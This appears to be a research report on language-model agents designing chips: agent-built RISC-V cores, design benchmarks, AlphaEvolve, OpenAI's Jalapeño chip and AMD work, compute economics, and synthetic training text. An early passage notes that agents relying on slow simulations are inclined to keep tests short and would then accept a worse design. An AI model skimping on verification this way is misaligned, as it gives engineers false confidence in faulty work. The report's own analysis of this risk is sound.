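Itoh and Kadomoto (2026), in *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, ran their design on an FPGA board. With human supervision, their agents turned a simple RISC-V processor into one that can start up to three instructions per cycle and execute them out of order. This kind of processor is far more complicated because it must track which results are ready. The new processor scored 5.61 CoreMark points per megahertz at 130 MHz, 12% more than the published figure for NaxRiscv, an open-source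 design, but used more than twice as much of the FPGA's logic.

Their most useful finding was that a short test can miss a slowdown. The agents had improved the part of the processor that predicts which way a program will branch. The new version needed fewer cycles in a trial of 10 CoreMark rounds, but 10% more over 8,000 rounds on the board. It ran faster until round 238, then became permanently slower. The cause was a different predictor, which determines whether an instruction that reads memory must wait for earlier writes. After an instruction made a certain mistake, this predictor imposed the longest wait. Since a waiting instruction can't repeat that mistake, the predictor never received the signal that would have corrected it.

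The agents fixed the fault, but they might never have seen it without the long test. Simulating all 8,000 rounds took 3.9 hours, while preparing the FPGA and running them on it took under 25 minutes. An agent that relies on slow simulations has a reason to keep its tests short, and with short tests the agents would have accepted the worse processor.

OpenAI has run comparable tests, separate from its work on its own Jalapeño chip and its work with AMD. In November 2026 it reported two sets of experiments on RISC-V cores. In one, its models optimized existing cores, and the other involved designing a core from a specification. OpenAI reported improvements to the existing designs and presented the work as evidence of progress with GPT-6 Astra. Optimizing an existing core is probably easier to check than designing a new one, since the original already behaves correctly and the agent can compare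 every new version with it.

### What the benchmarks found

The benchmark *IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) tested six agents on 24 digital tasks and 9 analog ones (analog circuits work with continuous voltages instead of ones and zeros). The agents had to turn a specification into a physical layout, choosing the circuit's structure themselves. Separate programs then tested how each layout behaved and whether it met the physical rules. These programs also analyzed the timing and power of the digital circuits, and simulated the analog ones with the unwanted electrical effects of the wiring.

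Across 396 runs, 25.0% of the digital submissions and 35.2% of the analog ones qualified. The total is consistent with each agent attempting each task twice, which would mean about 72 successes in 288 digital runs and 38 in 108 analog ones.

IC-Atlas also scores how efficiently an agent improves its design. It adds up the best verified quality so far over the course of the computing work, then reduces the total according to how many intermediate versions failed the checks. Suppose two agents both end with a quality of 1.2, so a benchmark that scored only the final design would rate them equally. The first has no valid design until 20% of the work is done, when it reaches 1.2, and all its later versions pass. It scores 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96. The second has no valid design until 80% of the work is done, which gives 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. If half its versions failed, a simple proportional reduction would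 leave 0.12.

The successful runs often improved their designs substantially. In the failed runs, agents overlooked how a change at one stage affected another, or could not repair a fault they had already diagnosed. Some lost a working design while trying to improve it, which careful record-keeping should be able to prevent.

In *Can AI Agents Really Complete RTL-to-GDS?*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents the finished RTL code of PicoRV32, a small open-source RISC-V processor, so the agents did not have to invent a circuit. The agents had to synthesize the processor, lay it out and make late corrections with commercial tools, under two timing targets. The team compared three agent architectures and four language models. It scored the final design, the stages each agent completed, and the quality obtained for the time and money spent.

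Written instructions for the design tools helped agents with individual steps, but did not make them finish reliably. Agents that got about equally far differed by a factor of up to 141 in value for time and money. A major source of failure in physical design was getting the exact form of commands wrong in Tcl, the scripting language that controls most design tools. Some commands work only in certain versions or modes of a tool.

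The lowest score comes from Build-a-Chip-Bench, which NVIDIA and ChipAgents released in October 2026. The best agent, which used Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. The benchmark's subtitle is "From workload specification to GDS", so an agent starts from the computation the chip must perform. ChipAgents' chief executive, William Wang, says the benchmark is harder than existing tests because it covers the complete design process, according to *英伟达、ChipAgents推出AI芯片设计评测* by the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻. ChipAgents sells its own design agents and may benefit if general models look weak, but the score is in line with the other two benchmarks. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, so the 16.6% figure may be out of date.

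### Why the demonstrations look so much better

Part of the explanation is that a demonstration needs only one success, so it resembles pass@k with a large k. An agent that completes a task in 25% of independent attempts has a 76% chance of at least one success in five, and its developers can publish that one. Krishna and colleagues say that their four designs are a subset of the tasks they tried. Real attempts are not independent, and an agent may fail some tasks every time.

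The specification probably matters more. Verkor's 219-word specification left few important decisions open, and its details were necessary. The limit on cycles per instruction led the agent to count cycles in its own tests to check whether it had succeeded, and without that limit it sometimes produced a processor that handled branches much worse. Most of the demonstrations also had an existing program that computed the right answers, such as Spike or NumPy, which lets an agent find its own mistakes at any time. An agent that starts from a workload has to decide what a good chip would look like, and tests will not reveal a wrong decision at that stage.

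Tools explain many of the other failures. Verkor and Hsu both used OpenROAD, a set of open-source layout tools with ready-made scripts, and Hsu's agent started its ASAP7 layout from an existing configuration for another RISC-V processor. Deng's agents, by contrast, had to operate commercial tools. *AutoEDA* (2025) found that a script can be almost identical to a correct one and still fail, and reports an average success rate of only 37% in one comparison of complete flows. The risk of failure also adds up over a long process, so an agent that completes each of six stages 80% of the time finishes all six only 26% of the time.

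A design's size seems to matter less than one might expect. Agents failed to lay out the small PicoRV32 processor reliably, yet one agent completed the large VerTQ design. Krishna and colleagues say that their first system also fixed bugs and timing problems in a much bigger out-of-order processor, and had no particular trouble with millions of lines of Verilog. But they give no success rate, and they add that experienced architects have to direct the agent on designs of that complexity. Size does make verification slower and more expensive, as the 64-token test of VerTQ illustrates.

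Human help can be so brief that it is easy to overlook. When the Verkor team moved its encryption circuit from an FPGA to ASAP7, it warned the agent in the instructions that one part would be too slow in its existing form and told it to divide that part into many pipeline steps. The instructions for the network switch ran to several pages. For three changes to their processor, Itoh and Kadomoto recorded that the human sent 11 messages, while the agents ran 115 simulations and tried 29 versions. The human also set the goals, suggested the out-of-order design and decided when to stop. A few sentences from an expert can prevent days of work in the wrong direction, but agents normally get no such help in benchmark runs.

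This help also limits the faster agents. Krishna and colleagues found that human review was the main bottleneck for their second system. The only remedy they know is for the designers to decide the main limits on power, performance and area before the agent starts.

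## What language models have contributed to commercial AI chips

The companies that make AI chips use language models to improve parts of a processor rather than to design a whole one. Engineers choose the architecture and write a working circuit, then ask a model for a smaller or faster version, which a tool can check against the original. Google, OpenAI and AMD have put circuits changed in this way into designs for real products. Models have also written kernels, the low-level programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a chip. Kernels are easier to improve than circuits because engineers can test a kernel on the actual chip and replace it at any time.

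### Google's AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. An engineer gives it a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs any version of the program and scores it. Novikov and colleagues, who built the system, described its loop in a white paper:

1. AlphaEvolve takes some earlier versions from a database and puts them in a prompt, together with their scores.
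2. Google's Gemini models propose changes to the code. A small, fast model supplies many ideas, and a larger one supplies fewer but better ones.
3. The evaluation function runs and scores each new version.
4. The database keeps the promising versions, including some that differ a lot from the current best, and the loop starts again.

The language models themselves learn nothing from this. Only the program improves.

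For the TPU, engineers gave AlphaEvolve the Verilog code of an arithmetic circuit in the matrix multiplication unit and asked it to reduce the circuit's area and power use. AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. (The sum of two 8-bit numbers always fits in nine bits, for example, so a tenth would be wasted.) TPU designers confirmed that the new code was correct and included it in an upcoming chip. The white paper gives no figure for the saving and reports that the synthesis tools independently caught the same waste later in the process, so the finished chip probably gained little or nothing.

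The kernel results were more useful. Large matrices do not fit in a chip's fastest memory, so a kernel cuts them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices. AlphaEvolve rewrote the rules for choosing the tile size in a kernel used to train Gemini. The team collected matrix shapes from real use, ran the search on half of them and tested the result on the other half, which guards against rules that work only on the shapes used in the search. The kernel became 23% faster on average, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. A 23% increase in speed saves about 19% of a kernel's running time, so this kernel must have taken up about 5% of the training time.

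AlphaEvolve also sped up a GPU kernel by 32% in one configuration. The kernel computes attention, the step in which a model weighs earlier tokens against each other. During the search, the team compared each version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. Google opened AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers in December 2025.

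### Smaller arithmetic circuits in Jalapeño

Jalapeño is OpenAI's first chip, made for inference (running trained models). According to OpenAI (2026), the company designed the chip, Broadcom handled the silicon implementation and networking technology, and Celestica contributed the boards and racks.

OpenAI's engineers began using language models on the design in early 2025. The fullest account is 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑* (2026), a Chinese news report on a technical post that OpenAI published in November. The report names GPT-4o as the first model used, while 雷峰网's *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限* names o3-mini. Both models were far weaker than those of late 2026.

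The models worked on two parts of the chip. In the vector unit, which applies one operation to many numbers at once, they changed the floating-point adders and multipliers, the circuits that convert between number formats, and how work is divided into pipeline steps. In the matrix unit, they redesigned circuits for dot products, which multiply pairs of numbers and add up the results.

An example adapted from 雷峰网 shows what such a change can save. A circuit multiplies 16 pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds the 16 products. Adding them one after another takes 15 steps. Adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs until one remains, still takes 15 additions but only four steps, so the result is ready sooner. The designer also has to decide where to put the registers that hold the data between clock cycles. Directly after the multiplications, they must store 16 products of 16 bits, or 256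 bits. After the first step of addition, they only need to store eight sums of 17 bits, or 136 bits, but the multiplication and that addition must then fit into one clock cycle. Synthesis tools normally leave such choices as the RTL code states them, so a model that rewrites the code has room to improve on the result.

One of Jalapeño's new multipliers takes up about 15% less area and produces a result in one clock cycle instead of two. A new adder is also about 15% smaller, with no change in delay. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI estimates that the models' changes reduced the standard-cell area of the whole vector unit by about 13% and of the matrix unit by about 10%. Standard cells are the library circuits that synthesis tools pick from, so these percentages exclude large memory blocks.

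The 13% figure is less firm than the 10% figure. In August OpenAI gave only 8% for the vector unit, according to *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis. The November post also describes the improvements as confirmed in tests of the finished silicon. Such tests can show that the new circuits work, but the saving is still an estimate because nobody manufactured the chip with the old circuits.

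OpenAI's talk at the Hot Chips conference in August gave a much larger figure, 56%, for a circuit that multiplies numbers in BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) lists it as a gain in power, performance and area over a human baseline, with no breakdown into the three. The figure applies to one type of small circuit and does not necessarily mean that the circuit shrank by 56%. OpenAI may have multiplied area by delay, which for the multiplier in the November post would give 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425, a reduction of about 57%. That is close to 56%, but the two figures may describe different circuits.

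OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, does not think the models found anything beyond human ability. Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* quotes him as saying that the company's experts would recognize a change from their own lists, but with 20 other items ahead of it that would have taken another month. On his account, the models saved weeks of expert time. On a project with a fixed deadline, this also makes the chip better, because the engineers would otherwise have had to leave out some of those items.

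### Kernels for a new chip

A new chip has no software tuned for it, which is one reason first-generation AI chips often disappoint. OpenAI used its coding agent Codex to write much of this software. Engineers started with correct but slow kernels, and an internal AI system then searched for faster versions.

OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than existing ones by human experts. The comparison covers only selected parts of one model, GPT-OSS. These are attention and the mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through only a few of many small networks. The whole model speeds up by less. If these parts took 60% of the running time and became 1.6 times faster, the model would take 0.4 + 0.6/1.6 = 0.775 of the original time, making it about 1.3 times faster.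 The human experts were also writing for a chip that had been in the laboratory for only a few months, so their kernels were probably less polished than those Nvidia's engineers have refined for years.

Shan and colleagues, who visited the laboratory, describe kernels of up to about 3,000 lines, with correctness checks and a custom tool for detecting errors. OpenAI also uses a simulator that predicts the chip's speed to within 5%, so the team can judge a kernel before running it on hardware. People guided the work closely at first, but Codex later wrote the kernels for DeepSeek R1's unusual form of attention without help from OpenAI's kernel engineers. Within two months, the team got three models with downloadable parameters running fast on Jalapeño: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. None of them was in the original production plan.

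Jalapeño's cores have to request data from memory well before they need it, and the best timing is hard for a programmer to work out. OpenAI chose this design anyway because it expected Codex to do the tedious search for that timing.

### The comparison with Nvidia

OpenAI tested Jalapeño on InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark for serving language models. OpenAI divided each chip's throughput by its rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for Nvidia's GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300.

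| Model | Nvidia system | Jalapeño, tokens per second per kilowatt | Nvidia, tokens per second per kilowatt | Ratio | Shortest response time, Jalapeño and Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 | 44,960 | 1.9 | 1.03 s and 1.80 s |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 | 11,781 | 1.7 | 1.65 s and 5.99 s |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 | 11,862 | 1.5 | 1.56 s and 5.31 s |

Dividing throughput by power makes sense for a company that is short of electricity, as OpenAI is, but it obscures how much more work each Nvidia chip can do. On DeepSeek R1, each Jalapeño chip processes about 13,700 tokens a second (19,641 × 0.7) and each GB300 chip about 16,500 (11,781 × 1.4). The comparison also uses rated power instead of actual consumption. OpenAI measured at most 550 watts of sustained power on Jalapeño in these tests, but gives no measured figure for the Nvidia chips.

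In the table's results, both chips produced one token per pass, but Nvidia's customers can also use multi-token prediction. In this technique, a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all the guesses in a single pass. Seven guesses can yield up to eight tokens per pass, depending on how many are correct. ServeTheHome reports that when OpenAI used multi-token prediction on the GB300 to run DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño's lead narrowed from 1.7 to about 1.5 times in throughput and from 3.6 to 2.2 times in response time. Jalapeño was still producing one token per pass. OpenAI expects the technique to cut Jalapeño's response times by a further factor of 3 to 5.

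OpenAI also advertises that Jalapeño has 104 times the throughput per kilowatt of Nvidia's GB300 system on DeepSeek R1. This figure compares the systems when each user receives 169 tokens a second, the fastest speed the GB300 system reached without multi-token prediction. Nvidia's system can reach that speed only when it serves very few users, and its throughput falls to 118 tokens per second per kilowatt, against 12,258 for Jalapeño. The advertised figure is therefore accurate but a poor guide to performance in normal use.

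Shan and colleagues watched the InferenceX runs in person and confirmed that Jalapeño's answers to a set of maths problems were as good as those from Nvidia chips. But OpenAI supplied the numbers, and every run used single requests of about 8,000 tokens with replies of about 1,000. Shan and colleagues consider such requests much easier than the long, many-step conversations of AI agents, for which they had seen no results.

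They also regard Nvidia's newer Rubin as the fairer comparison, since it uses the same generation of memory as Jalapeño. Compared with the Rubin results that Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave published in July, Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt and about the same number per dollar. Rubin was helped in those tests by multi-token prediction, which Jalapeño did not use. Both chips' software was immature, so their ranking could still change.

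### How much of the lead is due to AI

The smaller circuits can explain only a little of Jalapeño's lead. Shrinking the matrix units by 10% makes room for 11% more of them, and shrinking the vector units by 13% makes room for 15% more. Extra units help only when arithmetic limits the speed. When a language model generates text, the limit is more often how fast the chip can read the model's parameters from memory.

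Jalapeño differs most from Nvidia's chip in memory bandwidth per watt. It reads 15.4 terabytes a second at 700 watts, or 22 terabytes a second per kilowatt. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives 576 terabytes a second for a 72-chip GB300 system. Each of those chips therefore reads 8 terabytes a second at 1,400 watts, or 5.7 per kilowatt. Jalapeño has almost four times as much bandwidth for its rated power, largely because its designers chose newer memory.

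They also divided the chip into 64 slices, each with its own part of the memory nearby, and added a separate fast network for the exchanges between slices that are most common in language models. This reduces the time circuits spend waiting for data. OpenAI attributes the gains to designing the chip, memory, network, software and racks together.

AI-written kernels probably account for more of the lead than the smaller circuits do, because even the best hardware performs poorly with slow kernels. OpenAI's figures do not separate the kernels' effect from the architecture's. They also do not isolate the models' effect on the nine months from initial design to tape-out. OpenAI credits its models with speeding up parts of that work, but it also credits Broadcom's experience and close cooperation between its own hardware and software teams.

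### Changes to AMD's processors

AMD's case is a harder test of the models because AMD's engineers had already spent years optimizing the circuits. OpenAI's models received the RTL code for important blocks of AMD's flagship GPU and rewrote parts that calculate, control other circuits or move data. Synopsys tools then checked that each new version behaved like the original, and estimated its power, performance and area.

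This check is harder when a change affects timing. Suppose a multiplier took two cycles to deliver its answer and the new version takes one. If the next circuit still reads the output after two cycles, it may pick up the answer to a different calculation. Removing a register can cause a rarer fault. If the register held data while the next circuit was paused, the new version may lose a number only when a pause coincides with a new request, and so pass every ordinary test. The tools therefore have to compare the two versions over sequences of inputs, including pauses and resets. 雷峰网 notes that OpenAI has not disclosed which equivalence checks it used.

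The best blocks improved by up to 14%. OpenAI says the work took less than five months and would normally take about a year, though no team did the same work without AI for comparison. AMD has included some of the changes in designs it recently sent for manufacturing and others in the production design files for later versions. AMD also confirmed improvements of less than 10% in important blocks of its next flagship CPU.

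These results are for single blocks, and 凤凰网 warns against reading them as gains for a whole GPU or CPU. The published figures also combine power, performance and area, so a 14% improvement could be mostly a smaller circuit with no increase in speed. Some of the saving may disappear in the layout. For instance, if two operations share one adder, the circuit has fewer gates, but some data has to travel further, which adds wire and delay. Until AMD or its customers measure the finished chips, AMD's adoption of the changes is better evidence than the percentage, because a mistake in a flagship GPU would be very expensive and AMD had good reason to test the changes thoroughly.

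AMD (2026) says that joint work with OpenAI has also shaped its MI400 generation of GPUs and now extends to the MI500, and that agents, including Codex, help write code for these GPUs.

### Agents from the design-tool companies

Most chip companies do not develop their own language models and are more likely to get agents from the firms that sell them design tools. Synopsys announced its Autopilot platform in September 2026. Downing (2026), in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*, reports that the platform has seven specialized agents, which can work alongside a customer's own models and data, and that Synopsys plans to make it generally available by the end of the year. Cadence bought the startup ChipStack in late 2025 and released an agent under that name in February 2026. The agent writes design code and tests, and Cadence advertises productivity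 gains of up to ten times. Chip companies have not yet confirmed that figure in published comparisons.

OpenAI and Synopsys are also training a model, GPT-Synopsys, to operate design tools as a professional engineer would. It is meant to run the tools, read their reports on timing, area and verification, and propose the next version of a circuit. Agents often got the syntax of tool commands wrong in the benchmarks, which was one of the main causes of failure. The new model could avoid this problem because Synopsys knows its own commands and can generate as many examples as the training needs. Cost may be harder to reduce. According to 雷峰网, the model will be practical only if it can use the reports to abandon poor candidates before they go through expensive verification and layout runs.

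## How much computing power a better design yields, and how soon

A factory prints many copies of a chip on a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across, and then cuts them apart. A wafer costs about the same whatever the design, so smaller circuits can provide more computing power for the same money. The size of the gain depends on what else is in short supply, and its timing depends largely on what happens after tape-out, when the finished design is sent to the factory.

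### From smaller circuits to more computing power

Suppose that matrix units fill 30% of a chip and that a language model finds a way to make them 10% smaller, which is the saving OpenAI estimates for Jalapeño. (The 30% is an assumption.) The whole chip then shrinks by 0.3 × 0.1, or 3%. A wafer that held 65 of these chips now holds about 67, so it yields about 3% more computing power. In general,

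gain = 1/(1 − f × s) − 1

where f is the share of the chip that the circuit takes up and s is the fraction by which it shrinks. If several circuits shrink, their products f × s add up. With vector units that fill another 10% of the chip and shrink by 13%, the total saving is 4.3% and the gain is 4.5%.

The designers can also keep the chip the same size and use the free space to add 11% more matrix units. This option matters for Jalapeño because its main piece of silicon is already about as large as the factory's equipment can print in one exposure.

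The extra matrix units help only when arithmetic, rather than memory, limits the speed, and that depends on the work. Jalapeño can perform 13.4 quadrillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers and read 15.4 trillion bytes a second from memory, or about 870 operations for every byte. A 4-bit parameter takes up half a byte, and each token needs one multiplication and one addition with it, which makes four operations per byte. If the chip writes replies to 50 users at once, it uses each parameter 50 times per read, for 200 operations per byte. The matrix units are then idle most of the time, and adding more would not help. Arithmetic becomes the limit at about 220 users, or more in practice, because the chip also has to read stored data about each conversation. A prompt of 8,000 tokens allows 32,000 operations per byte, so more matrix units would help the chip read prompts faster.

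Electricity can also be the tighter limit, as it is for OpenAI. Shan and colleagues put the consumption of a 128-chip Jalapeño system at about 160 kilowatts, or 1,250 watts per chip including the host computers and network. The formula still works if f is the circuit's share of the power. If the matrix units use 30% of the chip's 700 watts, they use about 17% of the 1,250 watts. Cutting their consumption by 10% would let the same power supply run only 1.7% more chips.

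A revised version of Jalapeño, called B0, was already in the factory in August. Shan and colleagues expect it to do about 25% more work per watt than the first version, but they do not say how much of the gain is due to AI.

### Jalapeño's timeline

Published accounts of how long Jalapeño took differ mainly because they start counting at different points.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring the team and begins design work |
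| Late 2024 | The team has an architecture concept |
| About February 2025 | First RTL code |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| About May 2026 | First chips reach the laboratory |
| August 2026 | OpenAI publishes benchmark results |
| End of 2026 | Planned start of deployment |
| 2027 | Production increases, with most of the output late in the year |

Hiring to tape-out took about 16 months. ServeTheHome gives about nine months from the first RTL code to tape-out, which implies a start in February 2025. The May date is also an inference, based on Shan and colleagues' remark in late August that OpenAI had spent only three months testing real silicon. The May date conflicts with the timeline OpenAI showed at Hot Chips, which has Codex running in early 2026.

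Jalapeño took about a year to get from concept, in late 2024, to tape-out. Such a chip usually takes two to three years, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip To Bring The Heat*, which compares that range with the nine months, a period that began after the concept. A year is also consistent with the summary of Roach's (2026) *‘This is how AI should be used’*, according to which OpenAI halved the typical development time.

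Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* reports that OpenAI expected to deploy a limited number of systems in 2026 and more in 2027.

### What faster design does to the total

The time from tape-out in November 2025 to deployment in December 2026 is 13 months. If a chip takes 18 months to design and another 13 to reach users, the total is 31 months. Halving the design phase cuts the total by 29%, to 22 months. Even if design took no time, the chip would still need 13 months, so faster design alone can speed up the process by at most a factor of 31/13, or about 2.4.

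For a design phase of D months that becomes k times faster, followed by M months of other work,

speed-up = (D + M) / (D/k + M)

The limit on the speed-up is lower if the aim is to produce large numbers of chips rather than just the first few. Most of Jalapeño's output is due around the end of 2027, about 25 months after tape-out. With M = 25, halving the design phase shortens the total time by 21%, and instant design makes the whole process at most 1.7 times as fast.

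New chips can arrive more often than this suggests, because companies work on several generations at once. OpenAI's second chip was "deep in development" in August, and its third was taking shape. A team that needs nine months per design could tape out a new chip every nine months. But it would finish designing the second chip four months before the first went into service, too early to learn from the first chip's performance in use.

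### The months after tape-out

After tape-out, the factory makes the masks and builds the circuits on the wafer layer by layer, in hundreds of steps that take months. Another plant then joins each processor to its memory. Once the first chips arrive, engineers switch them on, look for faults and adapt the software, a stage called bring-up. They also run qualification tests to see whether the chips will last. A common test runs chips hot for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The chips for customers must go through the same factory steps as the samples.

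AI is already shortening the software work. Shan and colleagues saw Jalapeño's throughput more than double at some settings in under two weeks. In eight days, the team also went from running a model on 8 chips to running it on 32. AI can do much less to shorten the time a wafer spends in the factory, or a test designed to run for six weeks.

Avoiding corrected versions, which most custom chips still need, might save the most time. Jalapeño's first samples seem to have taken about six months to arrive. If a correction takes another six months, avoiding it saves as much time as cutting an 18-month design phase by a third. Models that find bugs before tape-out could therefore be more valuable than models that write RTL code quickly.

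The chips also need a data centre to run in. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of charts from a research institute, puts the time to build a gigawatt-scale data centre at about 2.1 years. This is longer than the 22 months in the example, so a company may have to start building the data centre before it starts work on the chip.

### Design or manufacturing as the bottleneck

OpenAI argued in June that if AI helps engineers design better chips faster, computing will become cheaper across the industry. There is some evidence that design holds companies back. Shan and colleagues point out that Meta and Microsoft have worked on AI chips for much longer than OpenAI without much success. Both companies can afford any factory, so they probably lacked a good enough design or the ability to carry it out.

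The analyst Peddie takes the opposite view in *OpenAI's Jalapeño*. He expects hardware supply and data-centre operations to be the constraints, not chip design. The Jalapeño chip's schedule supports him, since the design worked by August 2026 but most of the chips will come more than a year later.

OpenAI's next goal is 100 megawatts of Jalapeño systems, or 80,000 chips at 1,250 watts each. Tom's Hardware counts six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) around each processor, so OpenAI needs 480,000 stacks. At 65 processors per wafer, it also needs about 1,200 wafers, plus extra to replace defective chips. That is a modest order for a large factory, which processes tens of thousands of wafers a month.

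OpenAI's longer-term target is 100 times larger. It wants its own chips to account for 10 gigawatts of computing by 2029, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). If all of those chips were like Jalapeño, OpenAI would need 8 million of them, with 48 million memory stacks and at least 123,000 wafers. These figures leave out the electricity for cooling, and later generations of chips will have different needs, but the order of magnitude is probably right.

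Faster chip design is less help in getting more memory and packaging. Jalapeño and Nvidia's Rubin both use HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory. Both also depend on CoWoS, a packaging method from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC that mounts processors and memory side by side on a base with very fine wiring. When either HBM4 or CoWoS is scarce, making an extra Jalapeño may mean making one fewer Rubin. A new design increases total computing power only if it gets more out of the same memory, packaging and electricity.

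Epoch AI estimates that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In its sales data, inflation-adjusted spending on these chips rose from $22.4 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $60.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Much of the growth in computing power came from buying more hardware, which depends more on factories and power stations than on new designs.

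On this evidence, manufacturing and electricity seem to limit the number of chips more than design does. Good design is still very valuable under these limits, as Jalapeño's lead in work per watt suggests, though little of that lead came from the smaller circuits.

### Chips for particular models

If design becomes cheap, companies may order chips for narrower purposes. Suppose a specialized chip cuts the cost of serving a model by 20% but costs $400 million to design. It pays for itself only if the company would otherwise spend more than $2 billion on serving that model. If the design cost drops to $100 million, the threshold falls to $500 million. The threshold cannot fall to zero, because a set of masks alone costs tens of millions of dollars.

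Time is the bigger obstacle to designing a chip for a single model. Even if the design were instant, the chip would arrive about 13 months later, and by then the developer has usually replaced the model. A less flexible design can also waste capacity, as Shan and colleagues describe. Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and the startup Etched's chips multiply matrices on very large grids of circuits. If a grid is 256 columns wide and a matrix has 320 columns, the chip needs two passes and uses only 62.5% of the grid's capacity. A grid 64 columns wide needs five passes but uses all its columns in each one.

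Companies could instead build separate chips for reading prompts and for writing replies. OpenAI decided against this because the balance between the two tasks keeps changing. Say a company has 50 chips for each task, and the work shifts until 70% of it is reading prompts. The 50 prompt chips can handle only 50/70, or 71%, of the demand, while more than half of the reply chips are idle and still drawing some power. A hundred general chips of the same speed could handle all of it, so the specialized chips would have to be 1.4 times as fast to match them. Shan and colleagues think separate groups of chips can still be better when demand is large and predictable.

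Cheap design therefore seems more likely to produce chips for broad tasks, such as inference, than for individual models. It may also lead more companies to make their own chips. Anthropic confirmed in August that it was looking into this.

### Comparison with the long-run trend

AI chips were improving quickly before language models helped to design them. Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then rose to roughly 100% a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

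A longer comparison gives a similar rate. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but has roughly 200 times the performance. This makes it about 37 times as cost-effective, an improvement of 49% a year over nine years.

These figures describe theoretical peak performance, and the prices exclude servers and electricity. Epoch AI also multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long scores the same. Models that can use shorter numbers have therefore gained more than the trend suggests.

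A gain of 3% is worth about four weeks of ordinary progress at 49% a year. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026), a blog post about an interview with Brockman, describes how models started from components that engineers had already optimized and used large amounts of computing to improve them further. Brockman thought the experts would need an extra month to make such improvements themselves. At the trend rate, a month's delay gives up about 3.4%, so a change that saves 3% would barely have been worth waiting for. The change is worthwhile if a model can make it without delaying the project.

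Finishing a design nine months sooner could yield a gain of 35% at the trend rate, more than ten times the gain from the smaller matrix units. But this gain comes only once unless design keeps getting faster, and a company gets all of it only if the factory process and the memory are also ready nine months earlier. Jalapeño, for example, could not have shipped with HBM4 before memory makers were producing it.

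Cheap design could also lower prices by reducing Nvidia's profit margin. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and the GB300 at what Nvidia charges its customers. Shan and colleagues attribute part of Jalapeño's cost advantage to Broadcom's margin, which is high but lower than Nvidia's. A company that designs its own chip can therefore save far more than 3%, even if the chip is no better than Nvidia's. But while memory and packaging are scarce, these savings mostly affect who can afford the chips and do little to increase the number made.

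## Training on text written by models

More computing power lets a developer train a larger model for longer, but this also requires more text. Many developers now get part of that text from other models.

### The stock of human text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, mostly at Epoch AI, published *Will we run out of data?* in 2022 and revised it in 2024. The paper estimates how much public human text exists and when developers will have used all of it. Google's index covers about 250 billion web pages with roughly 7,000 bytes of plain text each, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, which gives about 440 trillion tokens. The full calculation, which varies each number within its range of uncertainty, gives 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

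Only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on, but developers can use good text several times. After adjusting for both, Villalobos and colleagues expect an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens in 2028. The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 400 trillion tokens in 4.2 years, which agrees with the researchers' median forecast of 2028 (range 2026 to 2032).

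Web text is limited in format as well as quantity. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a study by the data-curation company DatologyAI, estimates that less than 2.7% of web text is conversational, although people use language models mainly by talking to them. A model can write text in whatever format is missing.

### Four kinds of synthetic text

The methods differ in what the writing model is given. For example, a source paragraph might read, "Hard water leaves limescale in kettles. Limescale is mostly calcium carbonate, and vinegar dissolves it in about half an hour."

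| Method | What the writing model receives | What it might write |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from a stronger model | A question based on the paragraph: "Why does vinegar remove limescale?" | "Vinegar contains acetic acid, which reacts with calcium carbonate and releases carbon dioxide." |
| Rephrasing | The paragraph, with an instruction to turn it into questions and answers | "What is limescale made of? Mostly calcium carbonate. What removes it? Vinegar, in about half an hour." |
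| Writing from a topic list | Only the word "limescale" | A textbook chapter on water hardness, written from memory |
| Expanding a small collection | The paragraph and two things it mentions, hard water and vinegar | "The harder the water, the more often a kettle needs vinegar." |

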